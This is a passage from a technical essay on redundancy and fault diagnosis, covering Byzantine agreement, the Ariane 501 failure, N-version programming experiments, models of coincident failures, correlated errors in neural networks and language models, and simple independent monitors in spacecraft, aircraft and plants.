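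Antonante and colleagues apply these ideas to the software that self-driving cars use to detect obstacles. In one of their examples, two consistency checks fail, and five combinations of faults could explain the failures. Only one of the five involves two faults or fewer, so the diagnosis is certain if at most two faults are present, but it is a guess if there could be four.

Real tests sometimes give wrong results even when the tester is healthy. Antonante and colleagues note that the strict guarantee then becomes unlikely to hold even for a single fault. Instead, they limit the average number of mistakes per case, counting each fault that the algorithm misses or wrongly reports:

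true average ≤ average in the test data + N√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here N is the number of possible faults, m is the number of test cases, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. With six possible faults, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.26. An algorithm that averaged 0.10 mistakes per case in testing would therefore average at most 0.36 in use, if the new cases resemble the test cases.

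Identical copies easily exceed the limit of t faulty units. If the training data included no examples of hot coolant, three copies may all misdiagnose a hot pump and still pass one another's tests, because the stored cases have the same gap. In the model's terms, all three are faulty, and adding a fourth or fifth copy would only increase the number of faulty units.

### When a faulty unit sends conflicting values

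Without a trusted observer, the units must exchange values and reach agreement themselves. This is harder if a faulty unit sends "failing" to one unit and "sound" to another, which Hodson and colleagues call an asymmetric or Byzantine failure. Such a failure requires no malice. For example, a slightly late message may reach one computer just before a deadline and another just after.

Reliable agreement means that all healthy units adopt the same value, which must be the sender's if the sender is healthy. A classic theorem in distributed computing states that this takes at least 3f + 1 units if up to f are faulty and the messages carry no signatures. The usual methods assume that messages between healthy units arrive unaltered within a known time, and that each receiver knows the immediate sender of each message.

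Three units are too few to guarantee agreement when one may be faulty. Suppose A sends its diagnosis to B and C, which then exchange the values they received. B receives "failing" from A, but C reports having received "sound". B has the same information whether A sent conflicting values or C is misreporting what A sent, so B has to adopt "failing" in case A is healthy. But if A is faulty and did send "sound" to C, C has to adopt "sound" for the same reason, and the two healthy units disagree.

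A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to the other three, they pass on what they received, and each takes the majority of its three values. If A is faulty and sends "failing" to B and C but "sound" to D, each of the three has two copies of "failing" and one of "sound", so all adopt "failing". If D is faulty, B and C each get the correct value from A and from each other, so D can't outvote them. Handling two faulty units would require seven units in total and another round of messages.

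Unforgeable signatures reduce the number of units needed to tolerate one fault to three. C could no longer misreport A's message, and if A signed two conflicting values, B and C could compare them and detect that A was faulty.

Hodson and colleagues describe a lander that uses such an exchange. Three altimeters send their readings through three interface units to three flight computers. The computers exchange what they received in two rounds and then take the middle reading. The interface unit that sends each reading counts as the fourth participant needed to handle a Byzantine fault.

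The exchange only ensures that the computers use the same three readings. If all three altimeters share a calibration error, the computers will agree on the wrong height.

### Counting regions instead of copies

All these totals count units that fail separately. Two copies of pump 2's diagnoser on one server count as one unit, because a single power failure would stop both. Hodson and colleagues therefore count fault containment regions, which are groups of components that one fault could affect because they share hardware. To survive f failures, a system must survive losing f whole regions, so Hodson and colleagues require designers to spread each critical function over at least f + 1 regions.

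That leaves at least one working region, but the rest of the system must still identify which one to trust. This is easy if failed regions go silent, but if they keep sending plausible values, the system needs the larger number of regions. Three diagnosers can identify one faulty unit, but not if a shared server corrupts two of them.

Separate hardware doesn't prevent a failure that comes from shared software. Hodson and colleagues say the causes that can make several regions fail together include shared software, hardware designs, calibration processes, locations and power supplies. They say that some of these causes often remain in practice, and that the acceptable number depends on how much risk a programme will take.

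### Ariane 501

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, ended because two identical units failed in the same way. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes two inertial reference systems that measured the rocket's movements and orientation, using the same hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that would take over if the main computer detected a failure in the active one.

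Both units were running an alignment program that had no use after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4 rocket, it had allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, a feature engineers had used once, in 1989. They kept the program on Ariane 5 to keep the software consistent between the two rockets, and it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

One of its calculations converted a number related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The conversion failed in the backup first, about 30 seconds after lift-off, and in the active unit roughly 0.05 seconds later. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a press summary of the inquiry, calls the failures simultaneous, but the main computer had no backup to switch to because the backup had failed first.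 The reverse order would hardly have helped, since the backup would soon have failed for the same reason.

The specification required each unit to respond to any such error by signalling a failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. This would have been sensible if the processor had been damaged, but the hardware was sound, and Lions describes the result as the switching off of "two still healthy critical units". The software correctly detected an error, but the response treated a design error as a hardware fault, much like a wrong isolation.

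The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer read it as flight data. The computer turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket swung more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. About 39 seconds after the ignition sequence started, it began to break up, which set off its self-destruct system.

Lions traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. A second copy works well against such failures, but the programming error was certain to stop any unit that ran this software on this trajectory. Three identical units with a vote would also have failed together.

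Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these would stay within safe limits, and partly to limit the processor's workload. One of the three, horizontal velocity, did stay within safe limits on Ariane 4, where the same type of unit had never failed in this way. Like HAL's perfect record, that history was evidence only about conditions similar to those in which the units had already worked.

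The inquiry board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. That would probably have helped here, because the units' measurements were still usable when the alignment program failed. But best estimates can be wrong, as the spikes on Qantas 72 were. The board also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct.

Testing an identical copy in a simulated flight could have revealed the error before launch. The project's engineers had planned to include real inertial units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the trajectory from the actual flight, and it failed in the same way. The engineers could have run nearly the same test before launch with the planned trajectory. The correct output is known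 in a simulated flight, so the test can expose an error that two copies share.

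## Asking a differently built system

Two copies of a diagnoser share their design errors, so the operator of pump 2 might instead consult a diverse system, meaning a second diagnoser built in a different way. The argument for trusting its answer has three steps:

1. Different construction leads to different errors.
2. Systems with different errors are rarely wrong about the same pump.
3. If both report a worn bearing, the bearing is therefore very likely to be worn.

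The idea is older than electronic computers. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, by which he meant people who calculate. In the software version, called N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other, and the system acts on the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing flaps and slats. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

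The expected gain was large. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same case only once in a million cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

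Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed in just under 1% of cases.

Even independent programs will sometimes fail together by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that no program fails in a given case is

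P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × (p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇))

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would give about 127 cases in a million in which at least two failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, roughly ten times as many, including two in which eight programs failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

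Programs written at different universities still failed on the same cases. Version 8, from Virginia, failed in 323 cases, and version 20, from California, also failed in all 323. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only 0.00015, so a comparison with limited precision may treat the angles as equal. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

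The second step of the argument also has a gap, because programs with different faults can fail in the same case. Knight and Leveson write in their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. Comparing the faults in two diagnosers therefore doesn't show how often both will be wrong about the same pump.

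### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who led the writing of the standard definitions of fault and failure, advocated N-version programming. He and three of his former students criticised the experiment in several papers. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also reported different results from their own study of six programs at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

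Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed independently. Its specification was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which would make the programs more alike. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which the hypothesis of independent failures was also rejected. That experiment used a development method close to UCLA's and involved one of the critics.

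Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence, although their reply gives only their side. The critics may still be right that a better development process would reduce shared failures, but neither side had an experiment comparing processes. Both sides also relied on student programmers.

The experiment's results don't justify rejecting diverse programs altogether, although many people have cited them as a reason to do so. On average, three-program systems with a majority vote failed in 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Voting therefore made failures roughly 17 times rarer, but they were still more than 30 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently, which would have given a rate of about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues add that some of the three-program systems were less reliable than some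 of the single programs. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers, in which a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone.

For the most critical software, testing probably can't show how independent the failures are. Aviation authorities generally want less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flight. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to substitute for experimental evidence.

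### Why hard cases defeat different designs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains mathematically why programs can fail on the same cases even when separate teams write them. Some cases are harder than others, and different teams often find the same ones hard.

The model gives each case x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the probability that a newly written program will fail on it. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

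chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult, so in practice two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 5% of checks on fault-free pumps take place while the coolant is hot, which slightly changes the vibration. One in five of the diagnosers that teams might build would give a false alarm on any such check, and none would give one at other times. The average false-alarm rate is then 1%. If false alarms were independent, two diagnosers would both give one in 0.01% of checks, but the true figure is 5% × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2%, 20 times as high. If the first diagnoser gives a false alarm, the coolant must be hot, so the probability that the second will also give one rises from 1% to 20%.

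Engineers can't normally use this formula to predict how a particular pair will perform. They would need many separately written programs to estimate the difficulty of each case, and a real project has two or three at most.

### Making the designs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams choose their methods freely, so any differences arise by chance. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover teams that have to use different methods, A and B. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case:

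chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence predicts.

Suppose the second diagnoser for pump 2 uses the motor's power instead of vibration. Hot coolant doesn't affect it, but low mains voltage does. The voltage is low in 5% of checks, and the diagnoser gives a false alarm in a fifth of these. How often both diagnosers give a false alarm depends on when the two conditions occur:

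| When the voltage is low | Checks with two false alarms | Share of the first diagnoser's false alarms repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Never while the coolant is hot | 0% | 0% |
| As often with hot coolant as at other times | 0.01% | 1% |
| During half of the checks with hot coolant | 0.1% | 10% |

The last row could describe a plant where summer afternoons both heat the coolant and overload the electricity supply. Two quite different methods can still fail together there because the weather affects both.

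Negative covariance is possible, but engineers can't count on it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the covariance was positive for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another data set, a rather contrived one with deliberately planted errors. They also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different. If it is much less reliable than the first, the pair may do worse than two programs written with the better method.

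Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

Separate teams can't correct a mistake in a specification they share. A second team might have avoided the number overflow on Ariane 501, but the specification would still have required its program to shut down a healthy unit after such an error.

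### Putting a number on shared failures

Engineers often summarise shared failures in physical equipment with a single number, the beta factor (β). In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) defines it as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. He cites an earlier study that gives values between 0.07 and 0.4.

Suppose each of three channels fails 1% of the time, and β is 5%. A common cause then disables all three 0.05% of the time, and no vote can correct that. The other 0.95% are separate failures, which get past a two-out-of-three vote about 0.03% of the time. The shared failures therefore contribute more than the separate ones, even though they make up only one in 20 of each channel's failures:

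| β | From shared failures | From separate failures | Total failures of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| 7% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| 40% | 0.40% | 0.01% | 0.41% |

Adding more channels would reduce only the separate failures. With β at 5%, even 100 channels would fail together 0.05% of the time.

It is unclear whether β stays the same as channels improve. Suppose β is 5% and better manufacturing cuts each channel's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. If it reduces shared and separate failures equally, the shared failure rate drops from 0.05% to 0.005% and β stays at 5%. If it prevents only separate failures, the shared rate remains at 0.05% and β rises to 50%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which case is more realistic.

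He also shows that varying conditions affect hardware much as hard cases affect software. An emergency cooling system might have two pumps, where one is enough and each fails in 10% of emergencies. If every emergency is equally stressful and the pumps fail independently, both fail in 1% of emergencies. If one emergency in ten is so severe that any pump of this type would fail, both fail in 10%, and the second pump adds nothing. A pump of another design might survive some of those emergencies.

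Two systems with different designs can still fail together if they share something else. NASA's *HR-31*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, gives the example of different backup systems whose power cables all run through one conduit. Cutting the conduit would disable them all. It also warns that a crew member may be unable to override faulty automation if the manual controls use part of the same software.

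### What a second opinion is worth

In the earlier example of 100,000 checks, a second diagnoser with independent errors raised the predictive value to 90%, because it repeated only 1% of the first one's 999 false reports. If it repeated 20% of them, as in the hot-coolant example, it would confirm about 200 false reports along with 90 true ones, and only 31% of the confirmed reports would be true.

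| Share of false reports repeated | False reports confirmed | Share of confirmed reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 50 | 64% |
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 20% | 200 | 31% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |

In every row, the second diagnoser detects 95% of faults and has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, so its own test results can't show which row applies. Its agreement multiplies the odds of a worn bearing by 95 if it is independent of the first diagnoser, but by less than 5 if it repeats 20% of the first diagnoser's false reports.

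To find which row applies, engineers need to collect false reports from the first diagnoser and give the same cases to the second. They can start with reports that workshop tests have already shown to be false. If the second diagnoser repeats 20 out of 100 false reports, the estimated repeat rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1%, they would need about 300 false reports with no repeats.

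### Neural networks that share mistakes

A small, older experiment in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) shows how much two neural networks can overlap. It compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits, both trained on the same 60,000 images. One was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The other was convolutional, meaning that it scans the image for small patterns.

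On 10,000 new images, the fully connected network made 160 mistakes and the convolutional one made 42. They gave the same wrong digit on 19 images, almost half of the convolutional network's mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on fewer than one image.

Requiring agreement still reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 42 to 19, but the networks disagreed on 158 images, which someone or something else would have to classify. The difference in design also helped. When Doran and Reif instead paired the fully connected network with a version of itself that calculated with slightly more precise numbers, the two agreed on a wrong digit 112 times. Part of the improvement came from the convolutional network's greater accuracy, since it made only 42 mistakes and so couldn't have shared more than 42 with the other network.

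### Language models as second diagnosers

An operator could easily ask a language model from another company to check the first model's diagnosis. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In another data set, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

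Wrong answers aren't equally tempting, which explains some of this agreement. Two people who don't know the answer would also agree more than a third of the time. But agreement also depended on which models were compared. In the larger data set, it was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

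*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, after adjusting for accuracy. The models in both studies are now old. If the trend has continued, newer models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of wrong diagnoses that a second model would confirm. Suppose each of 100 machines has one faulty part out of four, and each model names the right part for 80 machines. If the second model is also wrong on ten of the 20 machines that the first gets wrong, and names the same wrong part for 60% of those ten, it confirms six wrong diagnoses. It also confirms 70 right ones, so 92% of the diagnoses on which the models agree are correct. That is higher than the 80% for one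 model alone, but lower than the 98% expected if the models' errors were independent.

These numbers are invented, and the real overlap for machine faults could be higher or lower. Kim and colleagues tested models on exam questions and on matching CVs to jobs. Two models trained on similar maintenance manuals might both associate high vibration with worn bearings, even in a plant where loose bolts are the usual cause. Giving both models the same summary of the readings would add another shared source of error, because both would lack any information the summary left out.

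Using the second model as a judge has a related problem. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others by its own answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Goel and colleagues similarly found that judges favour models like themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge against known answers. For a diagnoser, these would be cases where someone has inspected the part.

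Language models have also made diverse software cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using them to write many programs from one specification, where previously each additional program cost almost as much as the first. But if one model writes all the programs, they may share its mistakes, as the students' programs shared errors in geometry. Using several models would probably help, though less than one would expect from their different names.

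### Which differences are worth paying for

Few operators can afford a second diagnoser that differs in every respect. The following order puts the most useful differences first:

| Difference | Shared mistake it can prevent | Basis for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Confusing two faults that look the same in one kind of measurement | Physical reasoning and accidents |
| Sensors | Believing a faulty sensor | Physical reasoning and accidents |
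| Training data | Misreading conditions missing from one set of data | Mostly judgement |
| Algorithm | Errors from one way of processing the data | Limited experiments |
| Team | Individual slips and misunderstandings | Experiments |

A different physical principle comes first because it gives the operator new evidence about the fault, as the motor's power does for pump 2 and the valve position did on the Space Shuttle. A new algorithm can't do this if it uses the same data. A different principle normally also requires new sensors, which are the second difference. However, Littlewood and colleagues caution that a different principle doesn't guarantee independent errors in the software that interprets the measurements.

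The least certain part of this order is whether to change the training data before the algorithm. If the training data contain no hot pumps, any algorithm that learns from them may misjudge a hot pump, which is a reason to change the data first. But in the digit experiment, the overlap in mistakes dropped considerably when the type of network changed and the data stayed the same. Doran and Reif also trained two networks of the same type on separate halves of the data, but reported only their accuracy, not how many mistakes they shared. For language models, the effects of data and design are hard to separate because companies often keep their training data secret and probably use much of the same text.

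Separate teams come last even though they made a large difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Those teams wrote their programs by hand, so a new team also meant a new algorithm. A new team that trains the same kind of network on the same data would probably change much less. Separate teams are also expensive, and keeping them apart has the disadvantage that worried Boeing.

It takes less work to keep the same diagnoser and slightly change its input. Some faults appear only for very particular values, so a new reading from pump 2 may avoid them. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test in which researchers took programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment that had failed and ran them again with slightly different input. Depending on the fault, the chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%.

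## Independent monitors in spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants

An independent monitor is a separate and usually much simpler checker that can block a diagnosis or the action that follows from it. A second diagnoser has to work out what is wrong with pump 2, but a monitor needs only enough information to decide whether the diagnosis or action is admissible. It might contain a single rule, that pump 2 may stop only if pump 1 is delivering enough coolant to replace it. The rule requires no knowledge of bearings, and engineers can write it in a few lines and test it thoroughly.

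Such a rule limits the harm from a false report but doesn't make reports more likely to be true. In the earlier example of 100,000 checks, the diagnoser gave 1,094 reports, of which 95 were true. Suppose pump 1 is ready to take over 98% of the time, whether or not pump 2's bearing is faulty. The monitor then lets through 98% of both the true and the false reports, so the predictive value stays at 8.7%. The operator will still throw away good bearings, but the plant won't lose its cooling.

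### One report from start to finish

Suppose the diagnoser reports at two in the morning that the bearing of pump 2 is failing, and asks the control system to stop the pump. A fairly complete monitor would go through five steps:

1. Separate data: the monitor reads the vibration sensor, the motor's power meter and pump 1's flow meter through its own wiring, and uses no value that the diagnoser has processed.
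2. Plausibility: it checks whether the readings are physically possible and fit together. If the vibration is high while the motor draws no power, the vibration can't come from pump 2's bearing.
3. Persistence: it counts how many of the last 60 readings were high, and requires at least 40. A count is safer than an unbroken run, because the spikes on Qantas 72 kept ending before the filter's time limit.
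4. Permission or block: it allows the stop only if pump 1 is delivering at least 10 litres per second.
5. Fallback: if it blocks the stop, it calls the operator, tries to start pump 1 and repeats the check every minute.

On this night the readings are plausible and persistent, but pump 1 is disassembled, so the monitor blocks the stop. The report may still be true, in which case pump 2 is running on a failing bearing and could seize before morning. Blocking a report without a workable fallback replaces one danger with another, so the operator might have to reduce the plant's output to lower its need for cooling.

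### A simple channel that may be perfect

Two complex programs tend to fail on the same hard cases, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that a different multiplication is valid if one of the programs is simple enough.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might have no design faults.

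Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if no design fault will ever make it fail, however long it runs. They leave physical breakdowns aside. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB

A perfect simple channel never fails, so both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. In their proof, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect is fixed by its design, so knowing this wouldn't help predict whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand. The probability that the complex channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

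With two complex channels, the argument fails at that last point. If one diagnoser gives a false alarm, the coolant is probably hot, which makes a false alarm from the other more likely. A perfect channel has no hard cases, and the worst-case assumption already covers an imperfect channel.

Both channels may still share something, such as a sensor or a misunderstanding of what the plant requires. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes, which gives

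chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider the values in the top row of this table plausible for a well-designed system. The other rows show what happens when the channels are much better, and when the complex channel is always wrong:

| Complex channel fails | Simple channel is imperfect | Common cause | Limit on joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
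| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Always | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The bottom row is the useful one when an AI diagnoser's error rate is unknown. The limit still holds, but the monitor provides all the protection.

### Objections to the result

In the middle row, common causes account for nearly the whole total, so improving either channel further would barely reduce it. The value of 1 in 100,000 is a convention that Littlewood and Rushby take from British nuclear guidance, which recommends that assessors never claim a lower probability for common causes. They accept that this limit may be too cautious for systems with extreme reliability requirements, but note that one could also read it as a reason to distrust such requirements.

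C has to cover dependence between people's beliefs about the two channels, as well as dependence between the channels themselves. If the complex channel fails a test because its engineers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor will reasonably start to doubt the simple channel too. A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo does not assume that these beliefs are independent. It multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is below 1 in 10,000, has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be 85% confident that the chance of joint failure is below 1 in 100 million.

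The value of pB is mostly a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that thorough mathematical verification could support values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would also disprove a claim of perfection. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but so rarely that the failures hardly matter in practice.

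A pB of 1% means there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a design fault that could let through many dangerous requests. Most probably, it lets none through. People can also misread the figure as meaning that the monitor lets through one dangerous request in every 100. The average over all the monitors that such a team might have built is a fair basis for deciding whether to build one, but it doesn't describe what will happen at any single plant.

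A learned AI diagnoser belongs in the complex channel, not the simple one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that such models learn from examples and lack a well-defined specification, so there is nothing precise to prove them correct against.

### Perfect software with the wrong rule

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a monitor had reported a fault in one of the data buses, the shared connections that carry measurements between computers. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that the bus was corrupting data. But the stalling aircraft really was rolling that fast. The false fault report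 triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the displays.

The monitor followed its specification, so even a proof that its software was correct would not have helped. Perfection means only that the software applies its rule correctly. How well the rule indicates the event that matters (here a faulty bus) varies, and engineers have to measure it like any other error rate. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong solution on this aircraft. One of their alternatives is a checksum, a number sent with the data that lets the receiver detect corruption. With a checksum, the receiver would have accepted the unusual roll rates, because nothing had corrupted them.

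False alarms need particular care because the monitor alone causes them. When the monitor guards against dangerous actions, its imperfection matters only on the rare occasions when the complex channel fails. The two small probabilities multiply, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection greatly reduces the risk. The risk of a false alarm is not reduced in this way. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor might therefore need a chance of imperfection as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect version would rarely give a false alarm, or the consequences are mild. An unnecessary warning that makes a crew check the fuel is mild, but a blank display during a stall could be fatal.

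### Layers of fault protection in spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers arrange their monitors in layers, so that a higher layer can act if a lower one fails. A typical arrangement has five levels:

| Level | What detects the trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A unit's own tests | The unit recovers by itself |
| 2 | Central software that checks units and subsystems | The software reconfigures the unit or switches to a spare |
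| 3 | Alarms from the central software | A reconfiguration module restarts the main computer or switches to a spare one |
| 4 | Hardware alarms | The module switches to the spare computer and to survival mode |
| 5 | Ground control | Engineers send recovery commands |

The reconfiguration module is separate from the main computer, so it can act even after that computer's software has crashed. In survival mode, a spacecraft usually points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its radio on and waits. This protects the spacecraft but stops its scientific work, sometimes for days.

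Most AI diagnosers in space operations are at level 5. ATHMoS, for example, sends its findings to engineers. An onboard version would run alongside the central software at level 2. It could reasonably request extra measurements, or a switch from one reaction wheel to a spare. But a diagnoser that repeatedly gives false reports could use up all the spares, so a simple monitor might allow one switch and block any others until ground control approves them. The diagnoser should not be able to suppress the hardware alarms at level 4.

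Layers help only if there is a safe state and enough time to reach it. NASA's *HR-36* requires spacecraft that carry people to detect and announce faults in critical systems. It discusses the robotic Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 after spurious sensor signals led to a premature engine shutdown, and suggests that announcing the false readings could have triggered an override. The override would have had to happen on board, because a radio signal takes several minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. A lander also can't switch off its engines in mid-descent and wait. A monitor for such a lander would need a rule such as "the engines may not stop while the radar shows that the lander is still falling".

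### Command and monitor channels in aircraft

Airbus flight-control computers have a command channel that moves the control surfaces and a monitoring channel that separately calculates the same movements. If the two results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. This detects many hardware faults, but both channels normally follow the same requirements. On Qantas 72, those requirements included the weak filter for angle of attack. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as evidence that sensor-data processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. A simple monitor that compared the filter's output with the median of the three sensors would have detected the false value.

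A more recent A320 event involved the same kind of computer, but investigators have not yet explained what its monitoring failed to detect. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch between two elevator and aileron computers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's maintenance report, which identified computer 2 as the cause. Mechanics replaced it, and the system passed its test.

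Four weeks later, Airbus announced that this type of computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the next flight. If this vulnerability caused the event, the airline's report identified the right computer, but a replacement with the same software would have had the same weakness. The investigation is still open, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of the US record. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the new version added functions that the other channels didn't cross-check, but he says this is a guess.

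Aircraft also have maintenance computers, which collect fault messages from other systems for mechanics to read, usually after landing, and can't move a control surface. An AI diagnoser is suited to these computers or to systems on the ground, where it may trigger an inspection, a work order or a spare part order. A diagnosis can still affect flight control if people act on it, as when maintenance staff suggested that the Qantas 72 crew switch off an apparently sound flight computer. Advice that reaches a crew in flight needs its own check, for example against a list of computers that must not be off at the same time.

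Aviation guidelines allow a simple monitor to make up for a less rigorously developed main channel. Littlewood and Rushby note that a function at Level A, which requires the strictest assurance, can use a main channel developed to Level C if the monitor meets Level A.

### Separate safety systems in industrial plants

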